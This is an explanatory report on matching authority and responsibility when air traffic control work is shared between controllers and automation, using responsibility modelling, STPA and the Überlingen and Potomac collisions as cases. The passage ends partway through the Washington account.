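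In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett said designers should check that authority matches responsibility when they divide up the work. The check begins with a table showing who performs each function and who is responsible for the result. Where the two differ, there is an authority–responsibility mismatch. The responsible person then has to monitor the other party, since nobody can properly answer for work they haven't followed. Designers should subtract the effort of this added monitoring from the effort the automation saves.

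De Rooij and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht centre, provide a good case for applying Feigh and Pritchett's check. The centre controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It is interested in letting a computer fully direct some of the flights in a sector, starting with "basic" ones that need little thought. The computer would keep these flights apart and send them clearances. The controller would direct the rest, remain ultimately responsible for all the flights, and be able to take back any of the computer's at any moment. The table below applies the check to five functions in such a sector. It uses one of the options the Delft team considers, in which the controller has to solve any conflict between a delegated flight and one of the controller's own.

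| Function | Who performs it | Who answers for it | Mismatch? | Extra work for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find conflicts among the controller's own flights | Controller, with alerts | Controller | No | None |
| Clear one of these flights to a new level | Controller | Controller | No | None |
| Keep two delegated flights apart | Computer | Controller | Yes | Watch both flights |
| Send a delegated flight on a new route | Computer | Controller | Yes | Notice the change and check it against other traffic |
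| Solve a conflict between a delegated flight and the controller's own | Controller | Controller | No | Find out what the computer has been doing with the delegated flight |

Two of the five functions are mismatched, and both create monitoring work. In the last row, the controller performs the function and answers for it, so the check finds no mismatch, but the controller still has extra work because the computer has been directing one of the two aircraft. A table that treats functions separately does not show this kind of dependence. Responsibility models and hazard analysis can trace such connections further.

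Conflicts between a flight directed by the computer and one directed by the controller could be common. Controllers look for conflicts by comparing flights in pairs, and a sector with 20 aircraft contains 190 pairs. If the computer directs 8 of the aircraft, it has both flights in 28 pairs, the controller has both in 66, and the remaining 96, about half, are mixed. Most pairs never come near each other, and choosing simple flights for the computer should reduce the number of mixed conflicts. Still, delegating 40 per cent of the flights removes only about 15 per cent of the pairs entirely from the controller's work.

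The Delft team had already tested a shared sector in a simulation with six controllers. The controllers accepted the arrangement but seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated, as though they had dropped them from their mental picture of the traffic. This makes sense as a way to save effort, but it defeats the monitoring on which their responsibility depends, so a mixed conflict can take them by surprise.

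For the later task analysis, the team watched two Maastricht controllers for two hours each, discussed their work with them, and combined this with earlier research. The resulting flow charts show why an unfamiliar flight takes longer to handle. A controller typically compares the two aircraft's levels, then their directions, and considers their speeds only if both raise doubts. Before giving an instruction, the controller must also check that it won't create another conflict. With a delegated flight, the controller may have to do all this from scratch. The team has yet to measure how much longer that takes, and proposed an experiment in which computer-directed flights would suddenly appear in a traffic picture that controllers had already dealt with.

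The team considers two other ways of handling mixed conflicts. The computer could propose a solution and carry it out either when the controller consents or unless the controller vetoes it. Or it could steer its own flight around the controller's. The second option would save the controller work, but it could produce inefficient detours and would create another mismatch in the fifth row of the table.

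A more modest remedy would use Maastricht's existing displays. When the planning controller sends an aircraft a clearance by text message, the changed item on its label briefly turns magenta on the radar controller's screen. The computer's clearances could appear in the same way. The planner can also add a pair of flights to a shared list of possible conflicts, and the computer could do that for mixed pairs. Both measures would help the controller notice changes, but somebody would still have to be looking at the screen.

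### What controllers want

Air traffic controllers disagree about how much monitoring they should do. Svensson and Rönnberg surveyed 113 working controllers in Sweden, who had almost 21 years' experience on average, for *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, a study presented at an international aeronautics congress in 2022. One controller refused to be reduced to watching the system, while another asked to do only that.

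They agreed more about authority. Of seven statements about what a controller should be able to do, they rated two highest: trusting the automation and taking control from it whenever they wanted. They rated knowing the reasons for its suggestions and decisions lower, but still well above talking to it. They cared less about being able to delegate control than about being able to take it back. They preferred automation that offered suggestions to automation that made decisions without them or could take control from them. Many were comfortable with a computer carrying out an action once they had accepted it, which is level 5 and slightly beyond what the National Research Council panel advised for risky decisions.

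The survey records preferences, and the questionnaire didn't specify whether "control" meant full or partial control. Many respondents also answered "Don't know" when asked what kind of automation they would like. Even so, the Delft simulation raises a problem for the preference for being able to take control back, because a controller can have a button that returns a flight to manual control and still not know enough about the flight to use it well.

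### Should the operator answer for everything?

Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zurich, has argued that accountability should match control. She thinks designers should acknowledge the parts of a system that operators don't control, and that designers and the organisations that use the system should answer for those parts. Designers commonly assume that operators are in control and leave them to deal with whatever the system can't handle.

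The best argument for this is that giving operators a duty to oversee something they cannot control protects nobody. It makes the operator a convenient person to blame and gives the manufacturer less reason to fix the design. Manufacturers decide how much control operators have. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council panel's first report, gives the example of the Airbus A320, whose computers keep the aircraft within set limits that pilots can override only by switching some of the computers off. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, pilots can push past the limits. The captains of all three aircraft have the same legal responsibility, but the manufacturers have given them different powers to fulfil it.

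The traditional rule, by contrast, is that the operator always keeps final responsibility. The best argument for it is that somebody has to act when events depart from the plan, and the designer won't be there. In its first report, the panel expected controllers to remain responsible for the foreseeable future, partly because no amount of engineering and testing would eliminate failures. Operators who know that responsibility for some situations lies elsewhere might hesitate when those situations arise. A single rule also avoids arguments during an emergency about who is responsible. And as long as the law holds pilots and controllers responsible, they have a strong claim to the information and authority they need.

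Control is also often shared. An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in 1994 during a test flight with a simulated engine failure. According to the panel's 1998 report, the autopilot had calculated how to level off when both engines had full power, and it kept following that calculation after one engine lost power. The aircraft pitched up steeply and lost speed. The designers controlled that logic, but the crew could disconnect the autopilot. Matching accountability to control would mean examining the part each played, including whether the crew had enough time and information to see what was happening.

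Billings and Grote disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Billings made the pilot ultimately responsible, but he also set out what the pilot needed to bear that responsibility, and his principles count against any design that can't provide it. Grote would allow the automation and move accountability away from the pilot, as aviation already does for some functions, such as digital engine controls. Grote's approach is more honest for such functions, provided that someone is named to take over the accountability. Billings's is safer where people still have to step in, because it requires designers to make that possible.

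The shared sector at Maastricht would fall between the two. Under Grote's principle, the air navigation service provider and the manufacturer would be responsible for keeping two delegated flights apart, and the controller could stop watching them. But the controller could still take either flight back, and Maastricht's last-resort alert flashes two minutes before aircraft lose separation. The controller would have control during those two minutes only if he or she could understand the two unwatched flights in time to act. Designers would have to measure how long that takes, including for the slowest controllers, before they could fairly assign responsibility for what happens after the alert.

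## How does a responsibility become a procedure, a display and a test?

The rules require controllers to keep aircraft apart, but this duty is too general for a programmer to design a screen from or an examiner to test a tool against. Designers therefore have to divide it into smaller duties and work out what each requires.

Two methods help turn a responsibility into a procedure, a display and a test. Responsibility modelling, which British computer scientists have developed since the early 1990s, starts with the people in an organisation and what each of them must do. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works back from an accident to the commands that could lead to it.

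Suppose an air navigation service provider wants to introduce a tool that predicts conflicts several minutes ahead and proposes a solution. A controller who agrees with the proposal clicks to accept it, which enters the new clearance in the computer. The controller then gives the instruction by radio. Controllers have to type in any instruction they think of themselves.

An eastbound airliner is climbing to 35,000 feet, towards a westbound one cruising at 34,000. The controller tells the eastbound pilot to stop at 33,000 feet, to keep the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart, and the pilot reads this back correctly. Then another pilot calls, and the controller doesn't enter the new level. The tool's arithmetic is correct, but it still uses the old clearance, which has the eastbound aircraft climbing through 34,000 feet. It therefore predicts a conflict and proposes that the westbound aircraft descend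 to 33,000 feet to pass underneath. If the controller accepts, both aircraft will be at 33,000 feet, flying towards each other.

### Mapping the duties

In *Responsibility modelling as a technique for organisational requirements definition*, Dobson and Strens (1993) listed the obligations that come with a responsibility and separated those that people must carry out from those that a computer could take over. The latter became requirements for the software.

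Lock, Sommerville and Storer, in *Responsibility Modelling*, draw diagrams with three main elements: duties, the agents who hold them, and the resources those agents use. An agent may be a person, a role, an organisation or a piece of software. Resources include information and physical things such as vehicles. In their diagram of the flood plan for Carlisle, in northern England, the duty to collect information about evacuees had no agent, because the plan had never named an agency to do it. Readers can easily miss such a gap in a long written document.

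Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, distinguishes making something happen, which a machine can do, from taking the blame or credit for it, which only people and organisations can do. He also lists six ways in which a duty can go wrong. It may have no holder. Two agents may both act on it but interpret it differently. The holder may not have been told about it. The holder may lack the competence or means to perform it. The holder may have too many other duties at the time. A critical duty may also have no backup if its holder is unavailable.

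In the example, the FAA's rules give both the radar controller and the radar associate a part in entering clearances, so each may assume that the other has typed the new level. They also have the most to type when they are busiest. Checking that the tool's advice is based on the latest clearance is a separate duty, and nobody clearly holds it if the designers list only "enter clearances" and "assess advice".

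Once analysts know who holds a duty, they interview that person about the information it requires. Sommerville, Lock and Storer (2012), in *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems*, organise the interview around six topics:

1. what information the holder needs
2. how it reaches them
3. where it comes from
4. what they record, and why
5. how that record reaches other people
6. what happens if the information is missing, inaccurate, incomplete, early or late

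To check the advice, the controller needs to compare the level the pilot last accepted with the level the tool used. The controller heard the pilot accept 33,000 feet, but the screen may not show the tool's figure of 35,000 feet near the advice. The controller would then have a duty to make the comparison without seeing the level the tool used.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to AI and the people who develop it. It uses prompts such as "late", "missing" and "overloaded" to trace how a failure in one duty affects the next. In its simplest example, an AI system in a test car warns a safety driver about a pedestrian. If the warning comes late, the driver brakes late and may take the blame, since the AI contributed to the collision but can't be held responsible. The diagram can be extended to include the designers and the suppliers of training data, who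 could have prevented the late warning. Ryan and colleagues also applied the method to a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018. Because they already knew what the investigators had found, the exercise can't show that the method would have exposed the problem beforehand.

Hindsight also limits the evidence from the Scottish elections of 2007, described in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis* (Lock, Storer and Sommerville, 2009). The three researchers attended as accredited observers. Machines counted the paper ballots for the first time. At earlier elections, party officials had kept their own tally during the hand count and usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of the result, which was a useful check against corruption. The machines scanned too fast for this, so the check was lost without anyone having decided to abolish it, and the officials realised this only once the count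 was under way. Lock and colleagues believe that a responsibility model would have revealed the problem in time for people to discuss it.

### Working back from a collision

An analyst using STPA first names the losses to prevent, such as deaths in a midair collision, and the hazards that could lead to them. In this example, the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum.

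The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom. Commands run down from the air traffic controller to the pilot and from the pilot to the aircraft. Feedback, such as readbacks and radar positions, runs back up. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), each controller in such a diagram has a way of making decisions and a process model, an internal picture of whatever it controls. A "controller" here can be a person or a machine. In the example, no component is broken, but the air traffic controller's model shows the eastbound aircraft stopping at 33,000 feet, while the tool's shows it climbing to 35,000.

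The next step is to look for unsafe control actions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines these as commands that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) writes each one as a sentence that names who acts, whether they give the command, what the command is and the context. For example, a car's computer commands a shift into park while the car is moving. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table applies them to an instruction that the conflict tool has proposed.

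| How the command is unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does nothing when the predicted conflict is real |
| Given | The controller tells the westbound aircraft to descend when the tool has used an outdated clearance |
| Given at the wrong time | The controller gives the instruction too late for the aircraft to be 1,000 feet apart when they meet |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller stops a descent before the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart |

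The first two rows are in tension, because a controller who learns to distrust the tool will reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) turns each unsafe action into a constraint on what a controller shall or shall not do. From the second row, the analyst would write that the controller shall not give an instruction based on an outdated clearance. But a controller who can't see which clearance the tool used has no way to comply, so the analyst also works out how the unsafe action could come about. The controller might have forgotten about stopping the climb, or might think a colleague had entered it. The analyst also considers cases where the controller gives a correct instruction but the pilot doesn't receive it or carry it out properly.

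Thomas recommends looking for changes to the commands, feedback or responsibilities that would remedy these scenarios while they are still broad. The provider could improve the feedback by displaying the clearance behind each piece of advice. It could also give the software part of the checking duty. Many airliners transmit the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot. Once the eastbound crew has selected 33,000 feet, the tool can compare this with the 35,000 feet in its records and withhold the advice. The manufacturer would be accountable for whether the comparison works, and the provider for the decision to rely on it.

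*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) notes that analysts have used STPA on plans for spacing aircraft in American airspace. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal way of building the scenarios was more rigorous and repeatable in tests than the old way. It often caught previously unknown flaws, but it had more rules and took longer to teach. Thomas teaches and promotes the method, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

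The two methods work well together. STPA identifies the dangerous instruction and the circumstances that make it dangerous. Responsibility modelling shows whether anyone has the duty to prevent it and whether that person has the information to do so.

### How long the controller has

The controller will still have to check some advice personally, for example when an aircraft doesn't transmit its selected altitude. There is time for this only if the alert appears early enough.

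Two airliners approaching each other head-on at a combined 900 knots cover 15 nautical miles a minute. If the alert appears when they are 120 miles apart, they will come within 5 miles of each other, and so lose separation, in 7 minutes 40 seconds. If it appears when they are 30 miles apart, they will lose separation in 1 minute 40 seconds.

The controller can't know at first whether the conflict is real, so time spent checking reduces the time left to solve it. The table uses assumed durations for a real conflict between two aircraft at the same height.

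| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 seconds |
| Check the advice against the latest clearances | 40 seconds |
| Give the instruction and hear the readback | 20 seconds |
| Wait for the pilot to start the climb or descent | 10 seconds |
| Wait for the aircraft to move 1,000 feet, at 1,500 feet a minute | 40 seconds |
| Total | 2 minutes |

An alert at 120 miles leaves the controller 5 minutes 40 seconds to spare. At 30 miles, the controller has 100 seconds for a sequence that takes 120. The controller can then act in time only by not checking the advice, which shortens the sequence to 80 seconds.

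At this closing speed, if the whole sequence takes *T* minutes, the alert must appear when the aircraft are at least 5 + 15*T* miles apart. That is 35 miles for a two-minute sequence, or 50 if the controller first has to spend a minute on another pilot. At a slower closing speed of 300 knots, an alert at 30 miles gives the controller five minutes, so a sensible limit would be based on the time remaining rather than distance.

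Lock and colleagues argue that people can't be held accountable if the right equipment reaches them too late to use, but may be held accountable if they had it and didn't use it. By the same reasoning, a provider couldn't fairly discipline a controller for failing to check advice that first appeared at 30 miles. Under the same arrangement, a controller may have enough authority to match the responsibility at seven minutes but not at two.

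Around 2000, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was evaluating a conflict-detection tool that looked up to 20 minutes ahead by default. The tool left the last two minutes before a predicted conflict to a separate system, known as a safety net, which used only radar data. *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems* (Daouk, 2002), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, analysed the tool. Daouk wanted controllers to follow the safety net if the two systems disagreed, and to stop using the longer-range tool in an emergency, when aircraft no longer fly as predicted.

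### Four products

The provider can now write a procedure for the conflict tool. It might set a limit of three minutes, which allows for the two-minute sequence and one minute of other work:

1. The controller who gives an instruction by radio enters it before giving another, unless the delay would be unsafe. If the radar controller can't enter it, the planner does so and says so aloud.
2. Before accepting advice, the controller compares the level beside it with the last one the pilot read back. If they differ, the controller rejects the advice and corrects the entry.
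3. When less than three minutes remain, the tool withdraws its advice and the controller uses the radar and the safety net to separate the aircraft.

Withdrawing the advice relieves the controller of a check they may not have time to make, and the provider is accountable for choosing three minutes. But it removes help when the controller may need it most. Daouk instead recommended that a future tool for suggesting solutions highlight the best one, particularly for last-minute interventions. That would be reasonable if the software could confirm that its clearances were up to date, because the controller couldn't do so by then.

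The display needs one new element beside the advice, showing the level that the tool used for the other aircraft and the time when somebody entered it, such as "350, entered 14:02". The display also shows the time left before separation is lost. Daouk found evidence that controllers deal with conflicts in order of time and seldom think about how severe they are. If the selected altitude differs from the entry, a message replaces the advice and the controller can't accept the advice.

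The log entry records what the tool proposed, which clearance and software version it used, what selected altitude it had received, what the screen showed, and when the controller accepted or rejected the proposal. Sommerville ties evidence to each duty because whether someone deserves blame depends on their having done what the duty required. With this entry, investigators could tell whether the controller overlooked a visible mismatch or the screen showed none.

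The acceptance test covers both the software and the controllers. To test the software, engineers script the eastbound climb, change the crew's selected altitude without changing the clearance in the computer, and confirm that the tool withholds its advice. They can repeat this thousands of times with different speeds, angles and delays. To test the controllers, they switch off the selected altitude in a simulator and mix a few pieces of outdated advice into heavy traffic. They record whether each controller rejects the advice and how long the check takes. The slowest results matter more than the average, because the three-minute limit was set on the assumption that 40 seconds is enough.

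Such trials can expose a bad design, but they can't prove that mistakes will be rare. If 20 controllers each receive three outdated proposals and reject all 60, the result is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 5 per cent. Adding many more outdated proposals would make the controllers more alert. This is a good reason for the software to make the comparison whenever it can, with the controller's check as a backup.

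### Arguing that the change is safe

Before the tool enters service, the provider has to make a safety assurance case, which Ryan and colleagues describe as a justification that a system is acceptably safe in a defined context. The case may have to satisfy a regulator, and after an accident lawyers may use it to examine who had which duties and how well they performed them.

For the conflict tool, the argument might begin with the claim that controllers won't act on outdated advice. The provider divides this claim into requirements and attaches evidence to each. The scripted tests support the requirement that the tool withhold its advice when the levels differ. The simulator trials and training records support the requirement that controllers compare the levels themselves when the software can't. The times from the trials support the three-minute limit. Sommerville recommends checking that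 the goals in such an argument match what the people responsible understand their duties to be. The argument has a gap if the controllers don't know that it depends on them to compare the levels.

Daouk's thesis shows how engineers trace such links. She connected principles for dividing the work to numbered requirements, and recorded the reasons for some of them so that later engineers would know what they could safely change. But a link only records that somebody thought two statements belonged together, so counting links would not reveal whether the statements conflict. For example, one of her principles was that controllers should be able to hide a problem temporarily. She linked it to a requirement that the interface "must not allow optional displays when a conflict has been detected", which seems to rule that out.

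The safety argument also depends on assumptions about other equipment. The Expert Group of the Human Dimension (EGHD), which advises the European Commission, describes a case from 2013 in *Human factors integration in ATM change management* (2022). The developers of a radar upgrade assumed that it wouldn't affect controllers, but it made the short-term conflict alert less reliable. Controllers lost trust in the alert and stopped using it, and the problem took three months to fix. If the safety argument for the alert had listed the radar data it depended on, the upgrade should have prompted somebody to test the alert again.

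### Work as imagined and work as done

Critics object that written procedures describe work as managers and designers imagine it, rather than as people do it. Daouk acknowledged that air traffic controllers seldom follow procedures to the letter. She recommended combining the written rules with observation and controllers' own accounts, though she could consult only one controller for her analysis.

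Sommerville describes a British hospital where nurses had to update a database whenever a bed became free. The database was rarely accurate because nurses put patients first and sometimes forgot the update. They also delayed it deliberately to save a bed for somebody whose planned operation might otherwise have been cancelled. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew this, so when the database showed no free beds, she telephoned the wards or walked round to look. She discussed any empty bed with the nurses before releasing it. Sommerville concluded that it was probably impossible to design a process to keep the database accurate at all times. The arrangement let clinical judgement override administrative demands, and even the administrators accepted that this was often for the best.

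Controllers who type clearances into a conflict tool are in a similar position, because they have to interrupt urgent work to keep a computer up to date. Some entries will be late however firmly the procedure is worded, probably more in heavy traffic, so the safety argument for the tool shouldn't depend on prompt typing. This is the strongest reason for comparing the entry with the altitude the crew has selected.

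Designers can answer the objection by finding out how people really work, both before and after they settle the procedure. The EGHD wants providers to test paper prototypes with controllers early, then run simulations, and to keep checking their assumptions about how a change will affect people. It also wants staff outside the project to have a way to raise concerns. Simulations miss things, as NATS found at Prestwick when it left out the telephone calls that interrupt planners. After the conflict tool enters service, the provider should therefore use the logs to see how far typing lags behind the radio and how often controllers reject advice. If entries are regularly late at busy times, changing the tool is likely to work better than reminding the controllers.

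The EGHD mainly complains that projects often do too little of this. Its members described 11 changes from their own experience, and seven had harmed human performance. In 2022, for example, an airport introduced a function that gave tower controllers unreliable aircraft start-up times. The controllers had to check its calculations by hand, and in busy periods they didn't have time, so they ignored the function altogether. Supervisors had to restrict traffic, which cut capacity by 40 per cent.

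Members chose the cases themselves, so seven out of 11 can't be taken as the industry's failure rate. But the group found unchecked assumptions about operations behind at least four of the failures, which suggests a common cause that providers could address. It also blames the wording of the European regulation that governs such changes. The regulation requires a safety assessment that covers people as well as equipment and procedures, but its section on human factors deals only with stress, fatigue and psychoactive substances. The EGHD fears readers will conclude that a general safety assessment is enough.

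Cost is another obstacle, since human factors work comes early and the savings come later. The group cites a 1999 EUROCONTROL estimate that a design change costs 60 to 100 times as much after delivery as when engineers are still defining the system. Its figures for actual savings come from military projects, and it found no similar reviews in civil air traffic management.

### Requirements for working with AI

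Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out detailed requirements for AI that shares tasks and goals with pilots or controllers. The requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Designers can adapt them to an early concept or a nearly finished system, and to different degrees of AI autonomy.

Kirwan illustrates the requirements with a research project in which a pilot works with an AI assistant in the cockpit. He argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow how a complex AI system reached its advice, so the designers have to add explanations that pilots can use. Pilots who don't come to trust the assistant will reject its suggestions. This one worked example shows how to apply the requirements, but finding out whether they make cockpits safer would take trials.

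The conflict tool's explanation could be much simpler. A single line showing the level it had used for the eastbound aircraft would reveal the outdated clearance, while a full account of why it chose a descent over a turn might not.

Kirwan expects the important change to come when AI moves from cooperation to collaboration, a distinction he takes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A cooperative system helps a person under a division of tasks its designers fixed in advance. A collaborative one can take the initiative, negotiate and redistribute tasks as the situation develops. No AI system in civil aviation did this when Kirwan wrote. Collaboration would complicate both responsibility modelling and STPA, because analysts using either method start by drawing who does what. They would have to check every division of tasks the system allowed, and the pilot or controller would always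 need to know which one was in force.

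## How does responsibility change hands during a flight?

Pilots and controllers already transfer responsibility for keeping aircraft apart during a flight. For an airliner, the controller normally has this responsibility. It passes to the pilots when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend. It can also pass to a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft and agrees to keep clear of it. Each kind of transfer has gone wrong and ended in a midair collision, the first over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002 and the second beside Washington's Reagan National Airport in 2025.

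### Resolution advisories

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft's transponders, which also answer air traffic control radar. TCAS calculates another aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, uses its antenna to find the direction, and reads the altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft will be closest.

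BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigation bureau's report on Überlingen, gives the timings for flight above 20,000 feet. The system issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the aircraft would pass too close. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

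The system assumes that pilots will respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. Over the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft would climb or descend by as much as 750 feet, which could put them 1,500 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft climb or both descend, and the vertical gap between them may never grow.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the rule on who is responsible during such a manoeuvre. Under its 2002 text, once an aircraft departed from its clearance to comply with a resolution advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separation between that aircraft and any others directly affected by its manoeuvre. After the pilot reported the manoeuvre, the controller could pass on information about other traffic but could not try to change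 the aircraft's path.

The controller became responsible again in one of two ways. In the first, the crew reported that they had resumed their clearance, and the controller acknowledged the report. In the second, the crew reported that they were resuming it, the controller acknowledged this and issued a different clearance, and the crew acknowledged the new clearance.

The controller lost responsibility as soon as the aircraft moved, but regained it through a radio exchange. Until the pilot found time to speak, the controller might not know about the change. TCAS's design allowed it to send its advisories to control centres automatically, but in 2002 nobody had activated this function.

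### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet over Germany, on crossing paths. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that airspace by agreement.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
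| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend, and at that moment get the advisory "climb, climb"; the Boeing's crew get "descend, descend" |
| 33 | A third pilot in the Tupolev points out the advisory to climb; the captain replies that the controller is "guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
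| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on an advisory, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew get the advisory "increase climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to preserve separation, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their advisory. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their advisories accurately.

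The controller had become responsible for more work than one person could reliably do. Zurich rostered two controllers at night, but one went to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, under an informal arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. The other then covered the radar, planning and supervisory roles, helped by an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus, which neither controller had known about, into Friedrichshafen. He did this on a different frequency from the next desk, rolling his chair between the two desks.

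Technicians were working on the centre's computers that night, which put the radar into a backup mode without the visual conflict alert. That alert would normally have appeared about two minutes before the aircraft came too close. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The flight strips for both aircraft were available, but neither marked the point where the routes would cross.

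The main telephone lines were also off, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert on their screens about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

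Two more staff were in the Zurich control room to support the technical work, but nobody had told the controller what their jobs were. He was in the double bind that Woods described, responsible for the outcome without the means to control it. Skyguide, which ran the centre, accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The BFU's report does not assign blame, which the courts considered separately.

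### Two orders at once

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between the controller's instruction to descend and the collision-avoidance system's advisory to climb. The rules they could have consulted were inconsistent. One ICAO document prohibited manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, while another described the system's indications as "intended to assist" pilots and left them full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict.

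The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere it described looking out of the window and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer of TCAS called it a backup to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow its advisories even when these conflicted with a clearance. European guidance from 1998 was the clearest, telling pilots who received conflicting orders to follow the advisory. The crew had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator or, according to their airline, encountered an advisory in service.

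By the time the controller repeated his instruction, the Boeing had begun to descend on its advisory, so the ICAO rule, read literally, had already relieved him of responsibility for separating the two aircraft. He didn't know he had been relieved, and the Tupolev's crew had no reason to think his authority had changed. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after receiving the advisory. BFU considered this too long in general, but thought the crew could not have reported earlier on a busy frequency.

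ICAO now agrees with the American practice of following a TCAS advisory over a controller's instruction, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a web page for pilots. This is the right priority for an encounter like Überlingen, because TCAS recalculated the conflict every second and coordinated the two escapes, while the controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds and he didn't know about the advisories. A common rule also lets each crew predict what the other will do.

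But a rule can't guarantee that both crews will obey, so the system also has to work when one doesn't. EUROCONTROL tested a software change that engineers had developed before the accident. The change would have reversed the Boeing's advisory, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had then climbed.

### Visual separation

Unlike a resolution advisory, visual separation normally leaves time for discussion. Responsibility changes hands when the pilot of one aircraft sees another and takes over the duty to avoid it. Tower controllers can also apply visual separation themselves by watching both aircraft and giving instructions, but then the duty stays with them.

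*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident, describes the FAA's procedure for transferring responsibility for visual separation from controller to pilot. The controller tells the pilot the other aircraft's position, direction and type, and its intentions unless they are obvious. Once the pilot confirms that the aircraft is in sight, the controller tells the pilot to maintain visual separation. If the pilot instead reports the traffic in sight and volunteers to stay clear of it, the controller may simply approve.

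A pilot who maintains visual separation takes over the controller's job of keeping the two aircraft apart. If the aircraft are converging, the controller must tell the other crew about the traffic and say that visual separation is in use. The controller must still issue a safety alert if they become aware that the aircraft are dangerously close.

Near Reagan National, the usual minimum between a helicopter flying visually and an arriving jet was 1.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Visual separation has no minimum distance. That makes it useful in crowded airspace, but it also means a controller can't identify a particular distance at which the pilot has failed.

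### Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River. Its pilot was taking an annual evaluation with night vision goggles, and an instructor beside her was handling the radio. They were following Route 4, a published helicopter route that passed the airport at a maximum height of 200 feet. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching from the south.

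The jet had been heading for runway 1. To make room for departures, the tower controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, and they agreed. Their new path curved east of the river and then crossed Route 4 just before the runway.

Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about a regional jet south of the Wilson Bridge, at 1,200 feet and circling to runway 33. The instructor replied that he had the traffic in sight and requested visual separation, which the controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark.

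The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong lights. Investigators who tried night vision goggles near the same spot could see airplanes more than 16 miles away, but struggled to tell which was closest to the bridge. The instructor had answered almost at once and never pointed the jet out to the pilot. The word "circling" was missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording, probably because of poor reception, but "runway three three" was recorded, so the crew had some warning that the jet was not landing on runway 1. However, few northbound arrivals used runway 33, and the instructor probably expected any conflict to come from the stream of traffic ahead.

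The controller received a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later he asked whether the helicopter's crew had the jet in sight, without saying where it was. He then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller again approved, when the aircraft were 0.84 nautical miles apart and 15 seconds from colliding.

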